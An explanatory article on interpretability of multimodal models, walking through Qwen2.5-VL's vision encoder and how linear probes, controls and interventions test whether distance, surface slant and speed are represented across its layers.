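# How physical quantities such as distance form across the layers of vision encoders in multimodal models

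## How an image passes through a multimodal model

A multimodal model, or vision-language model, is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A user can give it a photograph of a street, ask how far away the white van is, and get a written answer such as "about 20 metres". To produce the answer, the model computes long lists of numbers, called vectors or activations, and revises them dozens of times. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Some study where in the computation they can recover a physical quantity, such as the van's distance, the slant of a surface or the speed of a car, and whether later computation uses it.

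Most openly published models have the same three parts, which *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) examines one by one. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors. A small network then converts those vectors to the width the language model uses. This network is called the projector, or the merger if it also pools neighbouring vectors. The language model processes the image and text vectors as a single sequence. A wrong distance in the answer can originate in any of the three parts, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

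The walk-through below uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest of three versions of a model by Alibaba's Qwen Team, which Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-VL* documentation dates to February 2025. Stronger models have since appeared, but this one is a convenient example because its weights are public and *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) tested every block of its encoder for surface slant.

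### From pixels to patch tokens

The encoder divides an image into square patches of 14×14 pixels, so an image of 224×224 pixels becomes 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 patches. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch holds 588 numbers. The Qwen Team also built the encoder for video and made it take frames in pairs. For a still image, the software supplies the same picture twice, which doubles the count to 1,176 numbers per patch. A linear map (a set of weighted sums) turns these into 1,280 numbers. This step is called the patch embedding, and its output is the patch token, the vector that represents the patch from this point on.

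At this stage a token depends only on its own patch. It can represent a colour, an edge or part of a dot, but not the decrease in dot size towards the top of the picture, because detecting that requires comparing patches.

### What a block does

The tokens now pass through 32 blocks. Block 0 in this numbering is the first block after the patch embedding, and block 31 is the last. Each block has two components, attention and a feed-forward network, and each component adds its output to the token's vector:

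x ← x + Attention(norm(x))
x ← x + FeedForward(norm(x))

Here x is the 1,280-number vector of a token, and "norm" rescales it to a standard size before the component reads it.

Within a block, tokens exchange information only through attention. The block computes three shorter vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of the others, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. For example, a token on the edge of a road may receive most of its input from other tokens along the same edge. The encoder runs 16 of these comparisons in parallel, called heads, each with vectors of 80 numbers. It also rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on the patch's row and column, so that the scores reflect the relative positions of the patches.

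The feed-forward network works on each token separately, computing new features from the information that attention has gathered from elsewhere in the image. It expands the token's 1,280 numbers to 3,420, applies a nonlinear gate and reduces the result back to 1,280. (The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the expanded width as 3,456, but the team's configuration file on Hugging Face gives 3,420, as do Zhang and colleagues.)

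Both components add to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After block 31, it equals the patch embedding plus 64 additions, two from each block. An early contribution therefore stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it, though it may become small relative to later additions. This matters for experiments that change a vector partway through the model and look for the effect further on.

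### Why the whole scene takes several blocks

The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* describes an encoder in which 28 of the 32 blocks restrict attention to windows of at most 112×112 pixels, or 8×8 patches. Tokens in these blocks attend only to others in the same window. This reduces computation, because the number of comparisons in full attention grows with the square of the number of patches. Only blocks 7, 15, 23 and 31 use full attention. The example image divides into four windows, one per quadrant, so a windowed block makes 4 × 64², or 16,384, comparisons per head, while a full-attention block makes 65,536.

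Tokens in the lower left quadrant therefore cannot contain any information about the upper right through blocks 0 to 6. Suppose the van stands at the lower left and the edges of the road converge at the upper right. The tokens on the van first receive information about that convergence in block 7, the eighth block. Blocks 8 to 14 can then process the combined information, again within quadrants, until block 15 next exchanges information between them. A larger photograph has more windows, and each one covers a smaller share of the scene.

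Windowed attention is only part of the explanation. Even with full attention in every block, the encoder must compute features before it can compare them. To detect that dots get smaller towards the top of an image, it has to find edges in the pixels, combine the edges into dots of a certain size, and then compare sizes at different heights. Each step takes at least part of a block.

Researchers often average all 256 tokens into one vector before they test it, which combines the four quadrants whether or not the encoder has already done so. A good result from block 2 can therefore reflect local information combined by the averaging, even if no single token represents the whole image. For video, in a lightly modified copy of the model's code on Hugging Face, even the full-attention blocks connect only patches from the same pair of frames. The encoder can register motion between two adjacent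 frames, but the language model has to make any comparison across a longer stretch of time.

### The merger and the language model

After block 31, the merger takes each 2×2 group of neighbouring tokens, joins their vectors end to end into one vector of 5,120 numbers, and passes it through a two-layer network that outputs 2,048 numbers. The table lists all the stages the image passes through.

| Stage | Vectors | Numbers in each |
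|---|---|---|
| Patches (picture supplied twice) | 256 | 1,176 |
| Patch embedding | 256 | 1,280 |
| Blocks 0 to 31 | 256 | 1,280 |
| Merger output | 64 | 2,048 |

The encoder outputs about 328,000 numbers and the merger about 131,000, or 2.5 times fewer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the 64 vectors are then inserted among the text tokens, just like any other token's embedding. The language model has 36 layers and writes its answer one token at a time. The multimodal model's successor, Qwen3-VL, keeps the same kind of merger but, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), changes the encoder and adds DeepStack, which also sends features from earlier encoder blocks into the language model.

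The Qwen Team trained this encoder from scratch, first to match images with their captions (CLIP pre-training), then to align it with the language model, and finally together with the language model. The training signal is largely text. If the encoder represents distance, it learned to do so either as a by-product of matching images to text or from any spatial questions and coordinates in the training data.

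### What counts as a physical quantity

A physical quantity, for the purposes of this subject, is a property of the scene that has a true value in a unit such as metres, degrees or km/h and that has to be inferred from the picture. The height of the van in pixels does not qualify, because anyone can measure it on the image. The van's distance does. For a simple camera the two stand in the relation

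h = f · H / Z

where h is the height in the image, H the true height of the object, Z its distance from the camera and f the focal length expressed in pixels. An adult of 1.8 m at 10 m and a child of 0.9 m at 5 m produce the same h. To get from h to Z, one needs H from somewhere else.

Familiar size indicates distance when the object is of a known kind, such as a van, which is roughly two metres high. Perspective also helps, since the parallel edges of a road converge with distance and objects on flat ground appear higher in the picture the farther away they are. A surface with a regular pattern shows a texture gradient: dots of equal size look smaller with distance and flatter with slant. When the camera moves, near objects move across the frame faster than far ones.

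"Distance" and "depth" can refer to several quantities, some harder to infer than others. Metric distance is the number of metres from the camera to an object. Relative depth is only the order of objects by distance, or the ratio of their distances. If every length in a scene doubled, including the distances to the camera, the image and all relative depths would stay the same. A model can therefore rank objects correctly while badly misjudging their metric distances. Calculating the distance between two objects requires the distance from the camera to each and the angle between their directions. For example, two posts 10 m and 14 m from the camera, seen 30° apart, are about 7.3 m from each other.

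Slant is the angle between a surface and a plane that faces the viewer squarely. Zhang and colleagues study it with pictures of two flat, dotted surfaces that meet in a fold, where texture is the only cue, and they distinguish two versions of it. Optical slant σ corresponds directly to the texture gradient in the image. Physical slant ρ is the true angle of the surface, and in their stimuli

ρ = σ − s · FOV / 4

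where FOV is the field of view in degrees and s is +1 for a fold that points towards the viewer and −1 for one that points away. With an optical slant of 45° and a field of view of 40°, the physical slant is 35° in the first case and 55° in the second. An encoder that registers only the texture gradient cannot tell these apart. The same worry applies to distance. If all the vans in a set of test images are the same size, pixel height predicts distance perfectly, and a researcher who recovers "distance" from the activations may have recovered pixel height.

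Speed depends on time as well as distance. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026) treats the speed of the camera's own car and the speed of another vehicle as separate tasks. The car's own speed can be estimated from the motion of the whole scene, while estimating the other vehicle's speed requires separating its motion from the camera's. Both tasks need a distance to convert a shift in pixels into a speed in km/h, so the difficulties of estimating distance also affect speed. A single frame contains no shift and provides only indirect cues: motion blur, the kind of road, and the typical speed of traffic on it.

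### Decodable, transferable, used

Researchers make three claims about a quantity such as distance that are easily confused. The first is that the quantity can be read from a layer's activations, the second is that changing it there changes what later layers represent, and the third is that the change affects the model's output. The weight on a parcel's label illustrates the difference. If a clerk weighs a parcel and writes "4 kg" on the label, anyone at the depot can read the weight there. If someone then swaps the label for one from a 9 kg parcel, staff at the next depot will record 9 kg if they copy the label, but 4 kg if they weigh the parcel again. Under a flat rate, the customer pays the same price whichever weight they record.

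The first claim is that a quantity is decodable at a given block. Researchers test this with a probe, a small and usually linear model that they fit to the activations for some images and test on others. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form it can extract. The encoder may still lack a dedicated representation of the quantity, because the probe may be inferring it from related information, as a person might guess a parcel's weight from its size. A failed probe doesn't rule out that the information is present in another form. Theodoridis and colleagues note that by "not encoded" they mean not linearly encoded.

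The second claim is that a change to the quantity transfers, meaning that it carries through to later stages. Activation patching tests this by copying the activations of one image, the donor, into the computation for another, the recipient. A probe at a later block then checks whether the donor's distance is still present. Patching intervenes on the network, whereas a probe alone only observes it. But because the outcome is still measured with a probe, a positive result does not yet show whether the change affects the model's answer.

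The third claim is that the model's answer depends on the quantity. Testing this requires changing the activations and checking how the output text changes. Theodoridis and colleagues ran a similar test by adding probe directions to a model's activations, or subtracting them, and asking for a short description of the picture. In one case, a person crossing the road disappeared from the description, while the rest remained broadly accurate. They report such effects for the presence, number and position of objects, but not for orientation. Several of their interventions took place in the language model, after the encoder, and none targeted a distance in metres. The study used distance as an experimental condition, with objects placed 5 to 50 m from the camera, so its steering results cannot establish whether the model's answers depend on physical quantities.

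Much of the evidence on the third claim is less direct and comes from comparing a probe's error with the error of the model's answer. For the car's own speed, Winter and colleagues report average errors of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h for probes and 10.2 to 16.8 km/h for the models' answers. The probes were trained on 6,000 labelled examples and the models answered without any, so part of the gap may be due to calibration, since an answer can depend on speed even if the model converts it poorly into km/h. Zhang and colleagues report stronger evidence for slant, where the models' stated angles hardly vary with the true angle and cluster on a few values such as 0° and 45°. A correct answer is weak evidence that the answer depends on the car's speed, because a model can guess a plausible speed from the look of a city street.

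## How a probe reads a physical quantity from a block

A claim that distance is decodable at a block rests on a probe's score, which depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the encoder. For example, a researcher would take six steps to find out at which blocks of the Qwen2.5-VL encoder a linear probe can read a van's distance.

1. The researcher collects images with a known distance to the van. A simulator gives exact values, while photographs need a laser scan or a similar measurement.
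2. They freeze the model, so that nothing they do afterwards changes its weights.
3. They run each image through the encoder once and store the patch tokens after the patch embedding and after each of the 32 blocks. For an image of 224×224 pixels this comes to 33 × 256 vectors of 1,280 numbers, or about 10.8 million numbers.
4. They average the tokens into one vector, or keep them separate.
5. For every block they fit a new probe, which predicts the distance from that block's activations.
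6. They test each probe on scenes absent from its training data and plot the scores against the block number. This curve is the layer profile.

The average in step 4 can cover the whole image or only the tokens on one object. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, averaged over objects when they tested 20 vision models on cues to depth such as occlusion, cast shadows and texture gradients. They stretched the grid of tokens to the size of the image and computed

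f = Σ M(p) · a(p) / Σ M(p)

where p runs over the pixels, a(p) is the activation vector at pixel p, and the mask M(p) is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. For questions about two objects, such as which is larger, they subtracted one object's average from the other's. The mask makes the probe's task easier than the model's, because it gives away where the object is.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

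A linear probe predicts the distance ŷ from an activation vector x as ŷ = w · x + b, where w holds one weight for each number in x. Ridge regression, the usual way to fit it, chooses w and b to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over the training images. The first term is the squared error and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with 1,280 weights could fit the distances in a few hundred training images exactly, chance variation included, and then fail on new ones. If X holds the training activations as rows and y the distances, both with their means subtracted, the solution is

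w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Two scores are common. R² compares the probe's squared error with that of a constant guess at the mean distance ȳ of the test images, and MAE is the average error in metres:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. One that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

In a simple example, each image has one activation. Four training images show a van at 10, 20, 30 and 40 m, with activations of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The mean distance is 25 m and the mean activation is 0. The solution then reduces to w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ), where x is the activation and y is the distance minus 25. Here Σxy = 70 and Σx² = 10, so the weight is 7 without a penalty, 5 with λ = 4 and 1 with λ = 60. The table applies each weight to four test images.

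| True distance (m) | Activation | Prediction, λ = 0 | Prediction, λ = 4 | Prediction, λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −1 | 18 | 20 | 24 |
| 20 | −1 | 18 | 20 | 24 |
| 30 | 1 | 32 | 30 | 26 |
| 35 | 2 | 39 | 35 | 27 |
| **MAE (m)** | | 2.75 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| **R²** | | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.29 |

A penalty of 4 helps here because the unpenalised weight was slightly too large for the new images. A penalty of 60 pulls every prediction so close to 25 m that near and far vans get almost the same prediction.

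R² also depends on the spread of the test distances. Suppose the unpenalised probe made the same four errors (+3, −2, +2 and +4 m) on vans at 22, 24, 26 and 28 m. The MAE would still be 2.75 m, but R² would fall from 0.87 to −0.65. R² values from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable, and an MAE is hard to interpret without the range of distances.

### How a profile can change while the encoder stays the same

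The penalty matters most when activations differ in size between blocks. If all the activations in the example were half as large, they would contain the same information, but the probe would need a weight twice as large and would incur a larger penalty. With λ = 4, R² would drop from 0.90 to 0.66. Every block adds to the residual stream, so the stream's size usually changes with depth, and using a single λ for the whole encoder can create a slope in the profile. Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, avoids this by rescaling each activation to a standard spread and choosing λ by cross-validation from values between 0.1 and 100,000.

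Averaging over the whole image can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose the van covers 8 of the 256 tokens, and at block 5 only those tokens contain its distance. They make up 1/32 of the average. If attention has copied the distance to all tokens by block 20, the signal in the average is 32 times stronger, even though the van's tokens hold no more information. The curve would then rise for a probe on the image average but stay flat for a probe on the van's tokens. Averaging can also make early blocks look better than they are, as the previous section explained.

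The vectors have the same width at every block of this encoder, so width cannot distort comparisons between blocks. It does matter at the merger, where it changes from 1,280 to 2,048, and in comparisons between models. Danier and colleagues checked whether extra width alone improves a probe's results. They fine-tuned DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, on their depth cues and joined its new features to the original ones. A linear probe on the wider vectors predicted depth to within a factor of 1.25 for 88.46% of pixels in indoor photographs, up from 87.78% with the original features alone. When they joined random noise to the original features instead, the figure was 87.56%, so extra width alone did not help, at least when the added numbers were unrelated to the image.

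More training data can raise a probe's score without any change in the activations. One of Dan's probes uses the language model's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether a statement about an image is true. On statements where a simple cue in the image is misleading, the probe beat the model's own answers by 3, 7, 10 and 15 percentage points when Dan trained it on 240, 480, 720 and 960 statements. A low score at one block may therefore mean only that the probe needs more examples there than at another block.

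### Linear, MLP, attentive and dense probes

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations. An MLP probe adds one or more hidden layers with a nonlinear function, so it can also use products, thresholds and other combinations. An attentive probe takes the separate tokens rather than their average and learns how to weight them. A dense probe predicts a value for every patch or pixel, producing a depth map instead of one number. Its simplest form applies the same linear map to each token. Danier and colleagues used this form. They note that El Banani and colleagues, who obtained generally higher depth scores, used a nonlinear decoder that combines several layers. Such a decoder gives more information about the model as a whole, but its results can't be traced to a single block.

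In *DepthCues*, nonlinear probes beat linear ones in all six tasks on DINOv2 and the depth-estimation model Depth Anything V2, though only narrowly for object size and texture gradient. In the task of deciding whether a shadow belongs to an object, the linear probe was close to chance, while the MLP probe reached 84% on DINOv2. The linear probe's poor result may be partly due to the form of the task, not only to the encoder. The probe received the difference between the two regions' averages, and if a match means that this difference is small in every direction, no weighted sum can express it.

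*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli et al., 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers trained probes to judge whether a video clip is physically plausible, using three versions of V-JEPA, which learns by predicting representations of hidden parts of a video; two versions of VideoMAE, which reconstructs the hidden pixels; and LTX-Video, a video generator. Their first benchmark, MVP, consists of pairs of similar clips, one plausible and one not. A pair counts as correct only if the probe classifies both clips correctly, so independent guesses would succeed on 25% of pairs. In IntPhys2, each scene has two possible and two impossible clips. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, so a random ordering would succeed on about 17% of scenes. The table gives the percentage of correct pairs or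 scenes at the best of four depths.

| Model | MVP: linear | MVP: MLP | MVP: attentive | IntPhys2: linear | IntPhys2: MLP | IntPhys2: attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 |
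| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 |

On MVP, the scores rise steeply for every model. The linear and MLP probes received the same averaged vector, so the 18 to 40 points between them come from the probe's nonlinearity alone. The attentive probe has more capacity and also receives the tokens separately, and Punzo and colleagues caution that its advantage may not come from modelling time. The ranking of the models also depends on the probe. LTX-Video has the highest linear score on MVP and the lowest attentive score. The scores on IntPhys2 are less regular, and its test set has only 51 scenes, so each scene changes the score by about two points. The attentive score for V-JEPA 2 had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across training runs.

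The best block also depended on the type of probe. For V-JEPA on IntPhys2, it was block 32 with a linear probe, 24 with an MLP and 16 with an attentive probe, counting the first block as 1. Some of this variation is probably noise, because there were so few test scenes. The coarser pattern was more consistent, with scores generally lowest a quarter of the way through the network. With an MLP probe on MVP, V-JEPA 2's score rose from 51.6% at block 10 to 86.3% at block 40.

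### What it means for a quantity to be "in" a block

A block computes its output entirely from its input, so it cannot add information about the image. Any image information that a probe uses to read a quantity from one block must therefore have been present in earlier blocks too. In Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, the patch embedding maps each patch's 588 distinct numbers to 1,280, which is enough to preserve them all. A sufficiently powerful probe could in principle read distance from these embeddings as accurately as from any later block, much as depth-estimation networks estimate it from pixels. The blocks differ in how simple a calculation can recover distance from their outputs.

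Linear probes are useful because every block begins by applying linear maps to the normalised residual stream, so the next block can use a linearly readable quantity immediately. A stronger probe can also detect information that a weighted sum misses but that later blocks can use through attention and nonlinear functions. However, it makes it harder to tell which block formed the quantity. The attentive probe of Punzo and colleagues has one self-attention layer followed by one cross-attention layer, so it resembles two additional blocks. Its score at block 16 partly reflects what blocks 17 and 18 could compute if trained for the task.

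A claim about decodability needs to specify the probe, for example "a linear probe on averaged tokens, trained on 6,000 images, reads distance at block 12 with an R² of 0.8". Plausibility is a different target from distance or speed. Whether a ball's final position is plausible depends on how it relates to the ball's earlier path, and a linear probe may miss that relation even if it could read the position and the speed separately. The weak linear scores on MVP therefore do not show that physical quantities are hard to read linearly.

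### Controls

Capacity is one reason a probe's score needs a baseline. The natural one is an encoder of the same design with random weights, which shows how much the probe can extract when the encoder has not been trained. Random weights still mix and transform the pixels, so such an encoder can do better than noise, as the depth results in the next section show.

Punzo and colleagues also retrained the attentive probe after swapping the labels at random within each pair or scene. On MVP, its score for V-JEPA fell from 95.1% to 10.1%, and its scores for the other models fell to 17% or less. This makes it unlikely that the original high scores came from a flaw in the data split or from memorised clips. But it is little evidence of whether the encoder or the probe was responsible for those scores. A large network trained on raw pixels would also fail with shuffled labels, because they leave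 nothing to learn that carries over to new clips.

Dan's results illustrate this limit. The probe at the last token of the prompt was right on 71.2% of the statements with a misleading cue, well above the 49.6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Dan then set aside statements about which object is closer and compared the probe with a model that received only measurements from the picture and a description of the statement. The probe scored 65.8% and this model scored 65.2%.

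Splitting the data by scene also prevents a probe from scoring well by recognising the scene. Two frames taken half a second apart on the same street show nearly the same picture and nearly the same distance. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can get the distance right by recognising the street. Dan kept all objects from one scene in the same cross-validation fold. Punzo and colleagues kept all four clips of each IntPhys2 scene together and checked that no pair, video or source event in MVP appeared in more than one split.

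Choosing the best block also requires its own data. If all 32 blocks were equally good and their test scores varied independently around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would be about 0.04 too high on average. The researcher would then report a peak where there is none. Danier and colleagues choose the layer on validation images and report its score on separate test images. In DINOv2, they found that the sixth of the 12 blocks was best for texture gradient, the ninth for occlusion and shadows, and the last for object size, perspective and the horizon. When Dan chose the layer separately within each training fold, the probe's advantage over the model's answers fell only from 14.8 to 14.4 points. Punzo and colleagues tune their probes on validation data but do not state which split they used to pick the best depth.

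Changing a video input can show which information a probe relies on. When Punzo and colleagues replaced each MVP clip with a single repeated frame, the attentive probes' scores fell by 72 to 84 points, and shuffling the frames lowered them by 14 to 49 points. On IntPhys2, however, the linear and attentive probes on V-JEPA 2.1 needed several frames but scored the same when the frames were shuffled.

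### Comparing the probe with measurements from the picture

None of these controls rules out the possibility, raised in the previous section, that a probe for distance is instead reading something like pixel height. The direct test is to predict the distance from 2-D measurements alone. Danier and colleagues ran a minimal version of this test, replacing the activations with pixel coordinates and applying the same mask, to check that an object's position in the picture did not reveal the answer. They also flipped their texture images at random so that the upper region was not always the farther one.

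Dan's *CueClash* makes a much fuller comparison, using rendered scenes with four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey ground. Sizes are random, so a model can't infer an object's size from its type. The model judges whether statements are true, such as that a cube would fit through the gap between two other objects. Each type of statement has a simple 2-D cue that gives the right answer exactly half the time. In this example, the cue is the pixel widths of the cube and the gap. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were 18 to 37 percentage points more accurate when the cue was right. Given the objects' coordinates on the ground and a definition of each relation, they answered 99 to 100% correctly. Dan concludes that the models fail at working out the layout from the picture.

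To see whether the information gets lost inside a model, Dan probed Qwen3-VL-4B, whose weights are public. The probes read the language model rather than the encoder. Layer 0 is the output of the merger, and later numbers are layers of the language model. For each of 7,002 objects in 1,252 scenes, Dan averaged the image tokens that the object covers and trained a ridge probe to predict the object's depth relative to the others in the scene. Dan then trained the same kind of probe on exact measurements from the picture instead: the position of the object's base, its visible outline box, its centre, its size, and the squares and products of these. A third model, gradient-boosted trees, adds up many small decision trees and can fit curves that ridge regression cannot. Its inputs also included the mean and spread of every measurement over all objects in the scene, which provide clues to the camera's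 angle and lens.

| Input to the predictor | R² for relative depth |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, merger output (layer 0) | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, language-model layer 16 | 0.93 |
| 2-D measurements, ridge | 0.87 |
| Visible outline boxes only, ridge | 0.86 |
| 2-D measurements of the object and the whole scene, boosted trees | 0.95 |

A ridge probe predicts depth better from the model's activations (0.93) than from measurements of the picture (0.87). The difference is too large to be sampling error, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.07, and the activations predict 48% of the variance that the ridge probe on measurements leaves unexplained. But boosted trees do better than either ridge probe using only the measurements, so the difference doesn't show that the activations contain information about depth that the measurements lack. Dan's interpretation is that the activations contain depth in a form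 closer to linear than the raw measurements do.

The geometry makes this plausible. For a camera that looks straight ahead from height C, the base of an object at distance Z appears

v = f · C / Z

pixels below the horizon. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the ground, that is 150 pixels at 10 m, 75 at 20 m and 37.5 at 40 m. The distance is proportional to 1/v, and a weighted sum of v cannot reproduce that curve. Dan's cameras tilt downwards and vary between scenes, which complicates the formula but leaves the relation curved. A network that straightens it out has done useful work, because a later layer can then read the depth directly. It has not found out anything that the position in the picture did not already determine.

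In these scenes, an object's position in the picture largely determines its depth. Depth has a correlation of −0.94 with the object's row, so the row alone accounts for about 88% of the variance. Dan's probes at layer 16 also read an object's column and row more accurately than its depth, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.99 compared with 0.93. One would expect this depth score from a model that tracks where objects are in the picture and roughly corrects for perspective.

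Some evidence points to a little more than that. When Dan trained the probes on the easier scenes and tested them on harder ones, which have lower cameras, the probe on activations reached 0.79 and the ridge probe on measurements reached 0.66. This suggests that the activations depend less on the particular camera, although the comparison does not include the boosted trees. However, a higher R² for depth did not make the overall layout more useful. A layout reconstructed from the activations gave the right answer for 80.2% of the statements, compared with 87.8% for one from the ridge probe on measurements.

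The control also has to suit the dataset. Pixel measurements work well in *CueClash* because everything stands on one flat surface. They don't determine the distance to a sign hanging over a road, and an encoder that recognises the sign could do better. In such images, an advantage over a flexible predictor with good measurements would be more informative than any R² on its own.

The model's outputs are far less accurate than its probes. When asked to draw the scene from above, Qwen3-VL-4B produced maps in which depth relative to width was only a quarter of its true value, and it answered 61.8% of the statements correctly. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on the true positions, while the model had no training for the task. Dan therefore also changed the activations directly, swapping the depths of two objects along the direction in which activations vary with depth. A swap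 at four times the natural size, applied at layer 12, flipped 8.8% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers about which object is closer as intended, against 2.9% for a random change of comparable size. The effect was gone by layer 20. The answers depend on these activations to some degree, but depth and picture row are so closely correlated in the scenes that Dan could not determine which the model was using.

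## Distance and surface slant across the encoder's blocks

Two studies from 2026 used linear probes to track a static physical quantity through all the blocks of a vision encoder. Zhang and colleagues probed for surface slant in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed for distance in an image classifier that is not part of any multimodal model. In both, the probes do poorly at the start of the encoder, best around the middle and somewhat worse at the end. However, the two studies' probes predict different kinds of target, and the slant target contains less geometry than its name suggests.

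### Slant from texture in Qwen2.5-VL-3B

Zhang and colleagues made 2,400 images of folded, dotted surfaces and kept 400 of them for testing. The images combine ten optical slants from 25° to 60°, ten fields of view from 5° to 60°, and two signs of curvature, convex (a ridge that points towards the viewer) and concave (a valley). Each of the 200 combinations appears with 12 random dot patterns. The test images have new dot patterns but largely the same slants as the training images.

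Optical slant is relative to the line of sight to the middle of a surface, while physical slant is relative to a plane that squarely faces the viewer. The two differ because the fold divides the picture in half, so the line of sight to the middle of each surface is a quarter of the field of view (FOV/4) away from the central axis. To convert optical slant to physical slant, a network has to subtract FOV/4 for a ridge and add it for a valley. It therefore needs the texture gradient, the field of view and the sign, which distinguishes a ridge from a valley.

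The researchers averaged the patch tokens at each position in the encoder. They fitted ridge probes for the three angles and, because the sign is a yes-or-no target, a logistic probe for the sign, which is also linear. Block 0 is the first block after the patch embedding.

| Position | Optical slant (R²) | Field of view (R²) | Physical slant (R²) | Sign (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | 0.03 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.565 |
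| Block 0 | 0.992 | 0.474 | 0.329 | 0.690 |
| Blocks 17–19 (peak) | 0.992–0.998 | 0.920 | 0.879 | 0.995 |
| Block 31 | 0.992–0.998 | 0.844 | 0.769 | 0.96 |

The jump in optical slant from 0.03 to 0.992 within a single block is largely an effect of averaging. The patch embedding is a linear map, so averaging its 256 outputs gives the same vector as embedding the average of the 256 patches. Because the dots are placed randomly, that average patch is nearly uniform. Its brightness depends on how much of the picture the dots cover, which slant hardly changes because it compresses the dots and the gaps between them equally. Averaging therefore removes the dots' shapes, although the separate tokens still contain all the pixels.

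Block 0 applies the first nonlinear functions, which can respond to a narrow dot wherever it lies within a patch. The average over tokens then measures how narrow the dots are overall, which is enough for optical slant but not for the sign. A ridge has its largest dots near the fold, where a valley has its smallest, so at the same optical slant the two pictures contain similar dots in different places. An averaged probe can separate them only after individual tokens have combined dot size with position.

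Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on three other multimodal models. LLaVA-1.5-7B and PaliGemma-3B have separate vision encoders (CLIP and SigLIP, respectively) trained to match images with text. Chameleon-7B converts the image into discrete codes and processes them together with the text in one transformer, so it has no separate vision encoder in the usual sense. The table gives each model's best score across all layers.

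| Model | Field of view (R²) | Physical slant (R²) | Sign (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.921 | 0.879 | 0.995 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.923 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.921 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| Chameleon-7B | 0.977 | 0.938 | 1.000 |

In all four, optical slant is close to its maximum from the first layer, while physical slant rises gradually and peaks past the halfway point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that physical slant needs deeper processing than optical slant because it requires understanding the 3-D structure.

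### How much of the slant score is only the sign

That conclusion depends on what number the physical-slant probes had to predict. In the example labels in Zhang and colleagues' prompts, valleys have negative slants, such as −62.778°. If the probes used the same labels, a large part of their task was to tell ridges from valleys.

The reported errors indicate that they did. For a probe on the model's vision tokens after the merger, the paper gives an R² of 0.828 and an MAE of 14.5°. Without signs, the 200 physical slants have a standard deviation of about 14.5° (the match with the MAE is a coincidence). An R² of 0.828 would then correspond to a root-mean-square error of

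14.5° × √(1 − 0.828) ≈ 6.0°

and an MAE can never be larger than the root-mean-square error. With signs, the standard deviation is 44.2° and the root-mean-square error comes to 18.3°, which is compatible with an MAE of 14.5°.

The signed target has a simple form. Multiplying the formula for physical slant by s, which is +1 for a ridge and −1 for a valley, gives

s · ρ = s · σ − FOV / 4

because s² = 1. Since the design combines all values of σ, FOV and s equally often, the variance of the target splits neatly into three parts.

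| Source of variation in signed slant | Variance (square degrees) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, at the mean optical slant of 42.5° | 1,806 | 92.6% |
| Optical slant around its mean | 125 | 6.4% |
| Field of view | 19 | 1.0% |

Predicting 34.4° for every ridge and −50.6° for every valley requires only the sign and gives an R² of 0.926. The best block of Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 0.879, the best layer of LLaVA scores 0.905, and PaliGemma matches the sign-only score at 0.926. A linear probe given both the sign and the exact field of view would score 0.936 without any information about steepness. Only Chameleon exceeds this, by 0.002.

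The probes may still have used steepness. A real probe decodes the sign with some noise, and graded information about steepness may offset the effect of that noise on its score. But an R² of 0.879 on this target cannot show that the encoder has combined texture, field of view and sign into a physical angle. Separate scores for ridges and valleys would be much more informative, because the sign is constant within each group.

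The target for optical slant must have been unsigned, because a probe at block 0 identifies the sign in only 69% of images, which would make an R² of 0.992 on a signed target impossible. The early optical slant and the late physical slant in the profile therefore differ mainly because optical slant measures steepness, while physical slant mostly measures the sign.

The results for field of view are better evidence that the middle blocks make a continuous quantity easier to read. Field of view varies independently of the sign, and the R² for predicting it rises from 0.474 at block 0 to 0.920 at block 18. Field of view describes the viewing geometry rather than the surface, but a network needs it to convert optical slant into physical slant.

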